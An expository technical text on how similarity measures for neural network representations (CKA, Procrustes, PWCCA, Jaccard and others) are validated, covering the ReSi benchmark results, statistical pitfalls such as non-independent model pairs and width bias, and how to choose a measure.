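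| Procrustes, not normalised | 0.62 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.58 | 1.00 / 0.55 |
| Jaccard | 0.43 / 1.00 | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.97 / 0.55 |
| PWCCA | 0.44 / 0.81 | 0.43 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.11 |
| RSM norm difference | 0.92 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.57 | 0.93 / 0.45 | 0.65 / −0.33 |

The last measure, RSM norm difference, takes the distance between every pair of inputs in each network and subtracts one network's set of distances from the other's. Unlike RSA and CKA, it does not correct for the overall size of the activations.

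**Shortcuts.** Klabunde and colleagues added a small coloured dot to each training image. The dot's colour always indicated the class for one group of networks, usually did for a second, and was random for a third. They compared the networks on images with randomly coloured dots. On ResNet18, 17 of the 24 measures score at least 0.97, so this test hardly distinguishes among them.

The graph networks are more informative. For these, Klabunde and colleagues created the shortcut by appending a code for the class to each node's features. On GraphSAGE with the Flickr dataset, most measures again do well, but PWCCA, the eigenspace overlap score and GULP reach only 0.43. As *ReSi* computes them, the eigenspace overlap score and GULP depend on which directions a layer contains, not on how strongly the inputs vary along each one. PWCCA uses that strength only in its weights. A plausible explanation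 for the low scores is that relying on the shortcut strengthened some directions and weakened others without adding or removing many. All three score at least 0.99 on ResNet18, so they can detect shortcuts in some networks.

The groups in the augmentation test differed in how heavily Klabunde and colleagues distorted the training data, which they did by adding noise to images or removing edges from graphs. On the OGBN-Arxiv graph, Procrustes scores between 0.72 and 0.74 on three architectures when the activations are normalised for size, and 1.00 on all three when they are not. On ResNet18, normalising raises the score from 0.58 to 0.71. The size of the activations evidently distinguished the groups on the graph but obscured them on ResNet18.

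Neither PWCCA nor CKA is consistently better at recovering the order of a network's layers. On ResNet18, CKA scores 0.87 and PWCCA 0.11, but for GraphSAGE on OGBN-Arxiv, PWCCA scores 1.00 and CKA 0.46. PWCCA also orders GraphSAGE's layers perfectly on Flickr.

PWCCA's low score on ResNet18 may be partly due to how the benchmark prepares the data. A graph network's layers all have the same width, so they need no conversion. The convolutional layers vary in shape, so Klabunde and colleagues averaged each one down to a seven-by-seven grid of positions. This still leaves up to 25,088 numbers per image for only 5,000 images. For measures that require more rows than columns, they treated each position as a separate row and kept every 49th row, which they call suboptimal. Seven other measures, including Procrustes and Jaccard similarity, all score 0.55 on ResNet18. Such different formulas are unlikely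 to share a defect, so the layers or their preparation probably caused the identical scores.

The test also assumes that each layer moves the representation further from where it started. But a network could stretch the representation along one direction in the second layer and shrink it back in the third. The first and third layers would then be more alike in shape than the first and second, and a measure that correctly showed this would score lower on the test.

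### Telling trained networks and architectures apart

An experimenter can also form groups from existing networks. Bo and colleagues did this with their 19 image models, first dividing them into trained and untrained networks and then by architecture. They scored each measure by d′, which expresses the gap between within-group and between-group similarity in units of their typical spread:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\text{within}}-\mu_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac12\left(\sigma^2_{\text{within}}+\sigma^2_{\text{between}}\right)}}$$

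Here $\mu$ is the mean of the pairs' similarities and $\sigma^2$ is their variance. The last column gives a sense of scale by showing how many pairs we would misclassify if both sets of scores followed normal distributions with the same spread and we classified each pair by whether its score was above or below the midpoint.

| Groups | Measure | Mean d′ | Pairs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and untrained | Procrustes | 3.70 | 3% |
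| Trained and untrained | Linear predictivity | 0.87 | 33% |
| Trained and untrained | CCA | 0.53 | 40% |
| Architecture families | Soft matching (the best measure) | 1.6 | 21% |

Soft matching pairs individual neurons but can split one neuron's match among several others, so it can compare layers of different widths. Unlike Procrustes, it does not allow arbitrary rotations, so it may detect effects of architecture on individual neurons that rotation would remove.

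It is less clear whether a good measure should separate architectures. Bo and colleagues applied the same score to comparisons of the models' outputs. Even the weakest of these comparisons separated trained from untrained networks with a mean d′ of 1.82, but the best reached only 0.65 for architectures. Convolutional networks and transformers thus differ more in construction than in behaviour, at least on these object recognition tasks. A low score for architectures might therefore be correct for a measure meant to reflect behaviour, but not for one meant to show whether two architectures solve a task by different internal means.

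Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, used narrower groups. All 35 of their image models were trained on ImageNet-1k, so differences in training data cannot explain the results. They grouped the models by architecture and by whether training used labels, and placed two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin, in families of their own.

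RSA separated these families best, with a d′ of 3.95, followed by linear CKA with 3.91 and soft matching with 3.59. Linear predictivity separated them less well. These three values are much higher than the 1.6 that Bo and colleagues found for architectures, probably in part because the families are more uniform. If a group of convolutional networks includes some trained with labels and some without, its members differ more, which lowers d′. The two studies' scores are therefore not directly comparable.

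Wu and colleagues also computed the silhouette score, which compares a model's average distance from its own family, $a$, with its average distance from another, $b$:

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

By this criterion, RSA and soft matching are much further apart, scoring 0.56 and 0.30. The two criteria can give different results because d′ depends on how much the scores vary, whereas the silhouette score depends on the relative size of the within-family and between-family distances. Suppose similarity is always close to 0.60 within families and 0.50 between them. If the standard deviation is 0.01, d′ is 10, but with distance defined as one minus similarity, the silhouette score is only $(0.50-0.40)/0.50=0.2$. The families are easy to tell apart even though members of one family are not much closer to each other than to members of other families.

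A similar test used brain recordings from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The groups were ten visual regions, and a good measure should give a higher similarity score to the same region in two people than to two different regions. Measures that preserve the arrangement of the inputs or the responses of individual units again separated the groups more reliably than linear predictivity. The ground truth here comes from anatomy, so an experimenter cannot retrain a region to make it more distinct, and two neighbouring regions may respond in much the same way.

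Because the measures capture different aspects of similarity, Wu and colleagues combined them. They turned each measure's scores into a network that links similar models, then repeatedly adjusted each network towards the average of the others and merged the results. This strengthens links that appear in several networks and weakens those that appear in only one. The merged scores separated the model families more sharply than any single measure did. However, reinforcing shared links also tends to make clusters more compact, so the sharper separation does not show that the scores for individual pairs are more accurate.

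### When a group has little in common

A measure can fail to separate groups because it is insensitive to the difference between them, or because the members of a group aren't alike. In the test with random labels, for example, one group of graph networks learned from correct labels, another from labels with a quarter of them wrong, and a third from labels that were all wrong.

The test requires the five networks trained on wrong labels to resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. But each seed also determined which wrong labels a network received, so each network had to memorise different answers, even though the data and training method were the same. Their representations may therefore not be alike, and might even be the least similar of all.

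We can work out what this would do to the score of a measure that reports it faithfully. Fifteen networks form 105 pairs, of which 30 lie within a group. Suppose the 20 pairs within the other two groups come first, then the 75 pairs from different groups, and last the ten pairs of networks trained on wrong labels. For each same-group pair, the AUPRC takes the share of same-group pairs among all pairs ranked at least as high, and then averages these shares:

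$$\mathrm{AUPRC}=\frac{1}{30}\left(20+\sum_{k=1}^{10}\frac{20+k}{95+k}\right)\approx 0.75$$

A faithful measure would thus score about 0.75 rather than 1, and a measure that wrongly made these networks look alike would score higher.

The actual scores on GraphSAGE and Flickr are mostly lower still. Fourteen of the 24 measures score between 0.42 and 0.46, so the wrong labels can't fully explain the low scores, and these measures must also have separated the other two groups poorly. If they ordered the pairs among the ten networks in those groups at random and still put the networks with wrong labels last, the expected AUPRC would be about 0.41.

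This arrangement also predicts the conformity rate, the share of comparisons in which a network is more similar to a member of its own group than to an outsider. For a network from either of the first two groups, the comparison always succeeds when the outsider was trained on wrong labels and succeeds half the time when the outsider is from the other of these two groups, so the rate is 75%. For a network trained on wrong labels, it never succeeds, so the average over the three groups is 50%. With GraphSAGE on the Cora graph, CKA, Procrustes and Jaccard similarity all have an AUPRC of 0.42 and a conformity rate of 51%. These results are close to the predictions, but other arrangements could produce similar numbers.

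RSM norm difference scores 0.92 on GraphSAGE and Flickr, so something in the representations distinguishes the groups. It may well be the size of the activations, since Procrustes also improves from 0.43 to 0.62 without normalisation. Uniformity difference, which reduces each network to a single number for how evenly its inputs spread out, scores 0.90. The networks trained on wrong labels may therefore have activations of similar size and spread while arranging the inputs quite differently. If so, RSM norm difference distinguishes the group without showing that its members have learned similar representations.

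On at least one dataset, the networks trained on wrong labels do resemble one another. CKA separates all three groups perfectly on OGBN-Arxiv with each of three architectures, and because CKA ignores the overall size of the activations, differences in size can't explain this. The wrong labels may have had something in common. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced a node's label, they never drew the correct class, so every seed's labels carried the same information about which class a node did not belong to. This information may have been easier to learn on OGBN-Arxiv, which has 169,343 nodes, than on Cora, which has 2,708. This is a conjecture, and one could test it by allowing the correct class in the draw. Giving all networks in a group the same wrong labels would address the original problem more directly, because they would then at least have learned the same task.

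The image version of the test leaves out the most extreme case, since its groups had 0%, 50% and 75% random labels. On ResNet18, ten measures separate these groups perfectly. Seven others score between 0.70 and 0.75, close to the value calculated above, so the networks with the most random labels may have had little in common here too.

Klabunde and colleagues checked their groups by comparing the networks' accuracy and dropped groups whose accuracies overlapped. For example, they excluded vision transformers from the augmentation test. But similar accuracy does not make a group uniform, because five networks trained on different wrong labels can all be inaccurate and still make different errors. Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully control what a network learns.

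Comparing many measures on the same groups helps locate the cause of a failure. If one measure clearly separates the groups, their representations must differ in some respect, and a measure that fails does not respond to that difference. If every measure fails, the groups may not differ as intended. In the shortcut test with the GAT architecture on Flickr, the best of the 24 measures scores only 0.57. Klabunde and colleagues observed that GraphSAGE was very sensitive to shortcuts while other architectures seemed more robust, so the GAT networks may have made little use of them. They suggest a similar reason for the weak effect on Cora, where the networks probably didn't need the shortcut to do well.

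### Recovering a known model

Model recovery avoids doubts about the groups because the experimenter knows which model generated the data. The experimenter produces artificial data from one of several candidate models, then fits every candidate to these data. If the method works, the model that generated the data should fit best. Researchers who compare artificial networks with brains assume this when they take the network that best fits the brain data to be the most brain-like.

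Flexible fitting can make the assumption false even in a simple example. The generating network has hidden neurons $(x_1, 0.1x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are again uncorrelated with variance 1. The only other candidate is the plain network from the earlier example, with neurons $(x_1, x_2)$. The data are an exact copy of the generating network's activations.

Without a penalty on large weights, linear regression predicts the data perfectly from either network, so it does not distinguish them. Ridge regression, which Bo and colleagues used for linear predictivity, adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. When it predicts a neuron with variance $s^2$ from a copy of that neuron, the prediction is only $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ times the neuron's activation. With $\lambda=0.1$, this factor is 0.91 for $x_1$ but only 0.09 for $0.1x_2$. The rival doesn't have this problem because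 its second neuron varies more, so a small weight is enough.

| Score | Generating network | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, no penalty | 100% | 100% |
| Variance explained, ridge regression | 98.4% | 99.2% |
| Correlation with each neuron, ridge regression | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.71 |

Ridge regression scored by variance explained picks the wrong network, although the right one is identical to the data. More data would not help, because the example already uses exact variances. Scoring by correlation removes the error but leaves the two networks tied, and noise would break the tie at random in a real experiment. Linear CKA identifies the generating network because it does not allow the second direction to be stretched freely.

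CKA has this advantage only when the data preserve the generating network's geometry. Suppose the experimenter records only $x_1+x_2$, a weighted sum of the generating network's neurons with weights 1 and 10. CKA is then 0.50 for the generating network and 0.71 for the rival, so it also ranks the wrong network higher. Regression without a penalty again produces a tie.

Model recovery tests a whole procedure, including how it fits the map, how it scores the fit and how much data it needs. The results apply most directly to measures that fit a flexible map, such as linear predictivity, and less directly to CKA or Procrustes, which have no free weights to fit to each neuron. The test also shows only which candidate comes first, whereas users of similarity measures often want the full ranking. In practice, no candidate is an exact copy of the brain or network under study, so even a method that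 always recovers the generating model may choose badly among candidates that are all wrong.

A measure can also give a high score when essential content is missing. Cloos and colleagues adjusted artificial data until various measures rated them as similar to recorded brain activity. Bo and colleagues report that linear predictivity and CKA could both give high scores to data that did not encode the variables needed for the task.

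## Statistical errors that affect both kinds of test

A test with a sound ground truth can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a similarity measure. The ground truth determines which pairs should score higher, but the result also depends on how many networks the tester compared, which inputs they used and how many measures they tried. Mistakes in these choices can make a measure look much better or much worse than it is.

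### Ten models are not 45 observations

An ordinary significance test for a correlation assumes independent observations, but the 45 pairs from ten models are not independent because they share models. If a network happens to have both unusually noisy activations and unusually uncertain predictions, that coincidence affects all nine of its pairs.

An example with ten models shows how large the effect can be. Suppose model $i$ has a peculiarity $a_i$ in its representation and an unrelated peculiarity $b_i$ in its outputs, and that two models differ by $a_i+a_j$ in representation and by $b_i+b_j$ in outputs. The Pearson correlation over all 45 pairs is then exactly the correlation between the ten values of $a$ and the ten values of $b$, so the pairs contain no more evidence than ten data points. Its standard deviation by chance is about 0.33, compared with 0.15 for 45 independent points. If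 the peculiarities are normally distributed, the correlation's magnitude exceeds 0.29, the usual 5% threshold for 45 independent points, about 41% of the time. Real pairs also differ in ways specific to the pair, which reduces the problem by an amount that isn't known in advance.

Ding and colleagues recognised this problem. They computed no confidence intervals for their sets with varying depth and deleted directions, explaining that these sets take many representations from each of ten networks, so any p-value based on independence would be invalid. They did give ordinary p-values for their challenge test on numerical reasoning, where most layers showed no significant correlation. A correct test would tend to give even larger p-values, so that conclusion stands, but a correlation reported as significant might not remain so.

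*ReSi* marks significant correlations with stars. In its graph and image tests, correlations earn a star from about 0.29 for most measures. For linear regression, whose score depends on which network comes first, the threshold is about 0.21, which is the value for 90 independent observations. Counting each pair of the ten models in both directions therefore makes the same models look like more evidence.

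The remedy is to shuffle models instead of pairs:

1. Write the similarity scores in a ten-by-ten table with one row and one column per model. Write the output differences in a second table, with the models in the same order.
2. Compute the rank correlation over the 45 entries above the diagonal, with the sign set so that higher is better.
3. Put the ten models in a random order and rearrange both the rows and the columns of the second table to match. Each model keeps its own nine output differences, but they now line up with the similarity scores of another model.
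4. Compute the correlation again, and repeat the shuffling $K$ times.
5. Calculate the p-value from the number of shuffles whose correlation $\rho_k$ is at least as high as the original $\rho_{\mathrm{obs}}$:

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{k:\rho_k\ge\rho_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{K+1}$$

If 30 of 999 shuffles reach the original correlation, $p$ is 0.031. This procedure is a Mantel test. It works because shuffling leaves each model's peculiarities intact. In the example above, the shuffled correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.33, so a correlation of 0.29 would not be unusual.

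For designed groups, a permutation test shuffles the group labels among the networks and recomputes the AUPRC each time. The shuffled scores also show the AUPRC's chance level. Fifteen networks can be split into three groups of five in 126,126 ways, but ten networks can be split into two groups of five in only 126, so even a perfect separation of the two groups can't give a p-value below 1/126, or about 0.008. Some of *ReSi*'s language tests have only two groups.

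Shuffling is valid only if the models would be interchangeable if there were no real relationship. The 100 models in Ding and colleagues' challenge tests come from ten pretraining seeds, and models with the same seed are related. A valid shuffle would therefore have to move all ten models from each seed together.

### Too few inputs for the number of neurons

Two unrelated neurons rarely have a correlation of exactly zero. Over $N$ inputs, their squared correlation averages about $1/N$. CKA adds up such squares over every pair of neurons, and two layers of $D$ neurons have $D^2$ pairs, so chance contributes about $D^2/N$ to the numerator. The denominator contains the same kind of sum within each layer, where each neuron also correlates perfectly with itself. If the neurons are independent and equally variable, two unrelated layers therefore score about

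$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{D^2/N}{D+D^2/N}=\frac{D}{N+D}.$$

With 64 neurons and 10,000 images, the bias is 0.006. It rises to 0.5 with as many neurons as images, and to 0.89 with eight times as many. Real neurons are correlated and behave like fewer independent ones, so the bias is usually smaller.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the bias also affects networks that are partly similar. In its model of two such layers, CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider and the number of inputs stays fixed, whatever the true similarity. PWCCA gets close to its maximum once the layers have about as many neurons as inputs. Measures based on nearest neighbours hardly have this problem. With $N$ inputs, two unrelated representations share on average a fraction $k/(N-1)$ of their $k$ nearest neighbours, however wide the layers are. For ten neighbours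 and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%.

This bias has little effect on a ranking when all networks have the same width, because it raises all scores by similar amounts. It can change the ranking when widths differ. If one designed group contains wide networks and another contains narrow ones, the bias raises scores more for pairs of wide networks, regardless of what they learned.

Gröger and colleagues correct for the bias by measuring it. They shuffle the rows of one representation, so that the activations for one image line up with those for another, and compute the similarity again. After 200 shuffles, they sort the 200 scores together with the original and take the 191st of the 201 as a threshold $\tau$, which unrelated representations exceed at most 5% of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

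$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Calibration can reverse the order of two pairs, as in this invented example:

| Pair | Raw CKA | Threshold | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wide layers | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Two narrow layers | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Shuffling inputs tests whether two representations are related at all. It doesn't replace shuffling models, which tests whether a measure's scores follow the ground truth. For CKA alone, formulas can also remove the bias without shuffling, and Gröger and colleagues found that their method closely matches one of them.

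A related error is to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report only the best match. A 12-layer and a 24-layer network have 288 pairs of layers, and more pairs mean more chances of a high score, so deeper networks look more alike. To correct for this, researchers can apply the same shuffle of the inputs to all layers of one network, record the best match for each of many shuffles, and compare the original best match with these. Calibrating each pair of layers separately does not correct the error.

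These corrections weakened a well-known claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when some process images and others text. More capable networks also tend to be wider and deeper, so both errors bias results towards this conclusion. Gröger and colleagues repeated the analysis with the corrections on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. The correlation between similarity and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours.

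They conclude that capable networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs. The evidence for agreement on neighbours is stronger. A correlation of 0.45 is compatible with some convergence in the overall arrangement, and the estimate is imprecise because the 204 pairs come from a much smaller set of models.

### Similarity among the inputs

Calibration by shuffling inputs counts everything that two networks share on the same images as genuine similarity, including what comes from the images themselves. Two photographs with nearly the same pixels produce nearly the same activations in the early layers of almost any network, even one with random weights.

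In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two random networks by adding different noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. The CKA between their first layers was 0.99. The original network and a copy fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of only 0.95, although they should have more in common.

To remove the influence of the inputs, Cui and colleagues compute a table $K^0$ of similarities between the raw images, in the same way as the table $K$ for a layer. They then subtract as much of $K^0$ from $K$ as a linear regression can explain:

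$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle K,K^0\rangle}{\langle K^0,K^0\rangle}$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two tables entry by entry and adding up the products. A small adjustment turns $dK$ back into a valid table of dot products, and CKA is then computed as usual. This deconfounded CKA was 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones. The example used only 20 images, so the bias from having too few inputs probably also raised the original scores.

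A larger experiment on the CIFAR-10 test set supports using the correction in early layers. Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on ImageNet with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and checked how many of these pairs scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. They made the random networks by either adding noise to the weights or shuffling them. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified none of the trained pairs against the noisy networks and 28% against the shuffled ones, while deconfounded CKA identified all of them in both cases. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. Networks trained on different datasets may have little in common in their deeper layers, so these low rates are not necessarily failures of the measure.

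The correction assumes that the similarities between activations depend linearly on those between pixels. Cui and colleagues found that a more flexible regression fitted about as well, and slightly better in deep layers. If two trained networks both preserve the arrangement of the pixels, their early layers really are alike, and the correction removes this similarity. It is appropriate when the goal is to measure what the networks share beyond their inputs. A simpler check is to report how similar untrained networks of the same architecture are on the same inputs.

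The choice of test inputs can also make two networks look similar when they rely on different features. *Obstacles to Inferring Mechanistic Similarity Using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović et al., 2023) examines such problems for RSA. Suppose one network represents only the size of an object and another only its colour. If every large object in the test images is red and every small one blue, the two networks arrange the images identically and RSA gives them a perfect score. With many images of all four combinations in equal numbers, the score would fall to about 0. The remedy is to choose test inputs in which the features vary independently. *ReSi* does this by using images with randomly coloured dots to compare networks trained with shortcuts.

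### Results that change with the dataset

Even without an obvious confound, two networks may be more alike on one kind of image than on another. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters. They computed linear CKA for every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 datasets, then correlated the 2,016 scores from each dataset with those from every other dataset.

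The correlation averaged 0.76, with a standard deviation of 0.12, so the order of the pairs is broadly similar across datasets, but many pairs change places. Models trained without labels on images alone were the most consistent, while comparisons between models trained on labelled images and models trained on images with text were the least. Photographs of aircraft and two sets of medical images gave rankings unlike those from almost any other dataset. Pairs with middling similarity varied more than pairs with very high or very low similarity, so the choice of dataset affects a test most when its pairs are in this middle range.

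The choice of dataset can also determine the result of a test against predictions. Ciernik and colleagues compared CKA with the difference in accuracy between models. On datasets covering a single domain, such as flowers, models with more similar representations had much closer accuracies. On ImageNet, which covers many domains, the relationship was weak because many pairs of accurate models had dissimilar representations. They suggest that models can classify varied images successfully in several ways, but need particular features to distinguish closely related classes. If so, the weak correlation on ImageNet does not result from a flaw in CKA.

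Gröger and colleagues' later result on convergence comes mainly from one collection of images and captions, although their experiment with videos gave a similar pattern. A single dataset is enough if it represents the inputs a researcher cares about. A researcher making a general claim about a measure should repeat the whole test on several datasets and report how much the results vary.

### Preprocessing is part of the measure

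The two versions of Procrustes in *ReSi* can rank the same pairs of representations differently, because only the normalised one ignores the overall size of the activations. Suppose two representations have the same shape but norms of 10 and 20. Their distance is 0 with normalisation and 10 without it. Two other representations both have norm 10 but differ in shape, and their distance is 0.89 with normalisation and 8.9 without it. The first pair is therefore the more similar one with normalisation, but the less similar one without it.

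A measure can score better with or without normalisation, as the graph and image results in earlier sections showed. The gap is also large for BERT, where Procrustes has an AUPRC of 0.49 with normalisation and 0.86 without it in the test with random labels on film reviews. Klabunde and colleagues point out that if normalising consistently makes results worse, the size of the activations may carry meaning that a measure should pick up. A tester can examine whether it does by comparing the norms of the networks' activations directly.

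Two measures with different formulas can give the same results in a ranking test. *ReSi*'s angular shape metric is the smallest angle between two representations after rotation, and it gets the same scores as normalised Procrustes in the results above. For normalised representations, the squared Procrustes distance is $2-2c$ and the angle is $\arccos c$, where $c=\lVert R^\top R'\rVert_*$. Both fall as $c$ rises, so they always rank pairs in the same order.

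Centring, scaling and averaging over tokens or image positions can each matter more than the choice between two formulas, so a measure's name is not enough to identify what a study tested. Testers should state these steps and, where more than one choice is defensible, report results for each.

### The best of many measures

If 24 useless measures each have a 5% chance of a significant result, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71%. The highest of their 24 correlations over 45 independent pairs would average about 0.29. Some measure always ranks first in a benchmark, so ranking first is weak evidence on its own that a measure works.

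*ReSi*'s main table lists correlations with accuracy difference for 24 measures in three settings: GraphSAGE on Flickr, BERT on film reviews and ResNet18 on ImageNet100. Of these 72 correlations, 17 have a star, while chance would produce about four if the pairs were independent. But six of the 17, all from the same BERT models, are negative, meaning that more similar networks differed more in accuracy. These six measures include PWCCA, linear regression and two that match individual neurons. Several of them respond to similar properties, so one chance pattern in a set of ten models may have produced several stars.

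The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 24 measures and a significance level of 0.05, each measure would need a p-value below about 0.002. This threshold is too strict when measures resemble one another, because they don't provide 24 separate chances of a false positive.

Shuffling the models can account for the resemblance between measures. For each shuffle, one computes the correlations for all 24 measures and keeps only the highest. A measure passes if its original correlation exceeds 95% of these maxima. Measures that always agree then count as one chance of a false positive, because including all of them gives the same maximum as including one. Gröger and colleagues use the same procedure for the best match among many layers.

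A researcher who wants a list of promising measures and can accept a few false positives may prefer the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Gröger and colleagues apply across their pairs of models. The procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,r/m$, where $r$ is its position, and accepts that result and all those before it. Under suitable conditions, at most 5% of the accepted results are false on average.

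When a tester picks a measure, layer or form of preprocessing because it scored best, luck has probably inflated its score, and none of these corrections removes that inflation. To get an unbiased estimate, the tester can train ten more networks from new seeds and test only the winner on them.

### A checklist for reading a published validation

- **Independent units.** How many separately trained networks are there, and did the significance test shuffle networks or treat pairs as independent?
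- **Size.** How many inputs are there per neuron, and do some pairs have wider layers than others?
- **Baseline.** How similar are untrained networks on the same inputs?
- **Inputs.** Do the features of interest vary independently, and does the result hold on a second dataset?
- **Preprocessing.** Which steps came before the measure, and does the ranking survive a reasonable alternative?
- **Selection.** How many measures, layers and settings did the researchers try, and did they confirm the winner on new networks?

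## Choosing a measure when the tests disagree

Different measures perform best on different tests among the six in *ReSi*, and the best measure on a single test can differ between text, images and graphs. A good validation result helps us choose a measure only if the test resembles the intended use, so the choice starts with deciding what the similarity score is supposed to show.

### *ReSi*'s overall ranking

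Klabunde and colleagues ranked the 24 measures on every combination of test, dataset and architecture, then compared the ranks within each domain. No measure leads in all three domains. CKA comes first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph networks. Jaccard similarity does best on images, although researchers have rarely used it there. Procrustes consistently ranks in the top half.

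They make these recommendations:

| Domain | Best overall choice | Best choice if output differences matter most |
|---|---|---|
| Language | CKA or distance correlation | Distance correlation |
| Images | Jaccard | Jaccard |
| Graphs | Measures based on nearest neighbours | RSA |

These are reasonable starting points, but an overall rank leaves out useful information. First, it ignores the size of the gaps between scores. In the shortcut test on ResNet18, twelve measures have a rounded score of 1.00 and three have 0.99. *ReSi* gives tied measures the best rank of their group, so if the rounded scores are true ties, a difference of 0.01 moves a measure down twelve places. In the random-label test on BERT, unnormalised Procrustes scores 0.86 and CKA 0.59, but they are only three places apart.

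An overall rank also gives noisy tests the same weight as informative ones. The accuracy-difference test's results on ImageNet100 were barely better than chance, but a measure's rank on it still counts. Because four of the six tests use designed groups, the overall rank mostly reflects that kind of ground truth, which may be irrelevant to someone who wants to predict outputs.

### One case: BERT on film reviews

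The next table gives the scores of five measures on BERT models trained to classify the film reviews in SST-2. Aligned cosine similarity rotates one representation onto the other, as Procrustes does, then averages the cosine between the two vectors for each input. The numbers in brackets are each measure's rank among all 24, calculated from the rounded scores.

| Test | Random scores | CKA | Jaccard | PWCCA | RSM norm difference | Aligned cosine |
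|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy difference | 0 | −0.06 (10) | 0.17 (4) | −0.33 (19) | 0.20 (3) | 0.02 (9) |
| JSD | 0 | 0.48 (7) | 0.54 (2) | −0.32 (24) | 0.24 (14) | 0.49 (4) |
| Random labels | 0.3 | 0.59 (7) | 0.35 (20) | 0.27 (23) | 0.91 (3) | 0.99 (1) |
| Shortcuts | 0.3 | 0.38 (13) | 0.64 (1) | 0.32 (22) | 0.37 (14) | 0.54 (5) |
| Augmentation | 0.5 | 0.61 (2) | 0.39 (12) | 0.35 (15) | 0.34 (16) | 0.45 (7) |
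| Layer order | 0 | 0.96 (8) | 0.96 (8) | 1.00 (1) | 0.84 (17) | 0.99 (2) |
| Mean rank | – | 7.8 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 11.2 | 4.7 |

CKA and Jaccard have the same mean rank but do well on different tests. Jaccard is among the best measures on the JSD and shortcut tests and among the worst on the random-label test, while CKA does best on the augmentation test.

Scores from different rows are not directly comparable. The tests with random labels and shortcuts had three groups of five networks, but the augmentation test had only two. With two groups, 20 of the 45 pairs share a group, so random similarity scores give an AUPRC of just under 0.5. Jaccard's 0.39 on augmentation is therefore worse than chance, though the same score on shortcuts would be slightly better than chance.

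PWCCA ranks first on the layer-order test, which compares layers of the same network, and last on the JSD test, which compares networks trained from different seeds. Ding and colleagues suggest that CCA-based measures may give too much weight to a layer's low-variance directions. They suggest that a new seed adds noise to these directions in particular, whereas layers within one network preserve them more easily. PWCCA's perfect score on layer order is therefore no reason to use it to compare separately trained models.

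RSM norm difference has a similar split, scoring 0.91 on random labels but only 0.24 on JSD. Concentricity difference, which compares how closely each network's activations point in their average direction, scores 0.96 and −0.02. The random labels were five new labels unrelated to the reviews, so a network trained only on them did not need to represent sentiment. Both measures detect how memorising labels changes the representation, but they are little help in identifying which normally trained networks make similar predictions.

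#### Predicting output differences

Suppose we want to know which BERT models make similar predictions. Jaccard looks slightly better than CKA on the JSD results, but with so few networks the 0.06 gap may well be due to chance. The choice is clearer if we also look at disagreement and two other language models. ALBERT is a BERT variant that reuses the same weights in every layer. Each cell gives the correlation with JSD, then the correlation with disagreement.

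| Model, film reviews | CKA | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 / 0.51 | 0.54 / 0.23 |
| ALBERT | 0.37 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.12 |
| SmolLM2 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.24 / 0.06 |

CKA is a better choice than Jaccard here for comparing predicted classes. For predicted probabilities, either measure works for BERT, but CKA does better on SmolLM2. These choices may not hold for other tasks. On the sentence pairs of MNLI, CKA's correlation with disagreement is 0.57 for ALBERT but −0.01 for BERT.

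#### Detecting reliance on a shortcut

For the shortcut test, Klabunde and colleagues put a special token in front of each review. In the three groups they kept, the token matched the correct label for 55.8% (the share of the more common label), 88.9% or 100% of the training reviews. They couldn't use 0% because, with only two labels, a token that is always wrong lets a model infer the correct label as well as one that is always right.

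Jaccard and two other neighbour-based measures score highest on this test, at 0.64, while CKA scores 0.38, barely above chance. Jaccard may do well because a network that relies on the token places reviews with the same token close together, whatever their sentiment, which changes each review's nearest neighbours.

The reason CKA fails is less clear. One possibility is that networks within one of the groups differ a lot from each other. AUPRC ranks all pairs in a single list, so this variation would lower CKA's score even if every network were still closest to its own group. The conformity rate doesn't pool the pairs, so it would show whether this happened.

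Even the best measure on this test, with an AUPRC of 0.64, is not accurate enough to judge a single pair. For each same-group pair, on average, about a third of the pairs ranked at least as high come from different groups.

Jaccard is therefore a reasonable choice for both purposes if "output differences" means differences in BERT's probabilities on film reviews. If it means differences in the predicted classes, CKA is better for the first purpose and Jaccard for the second.

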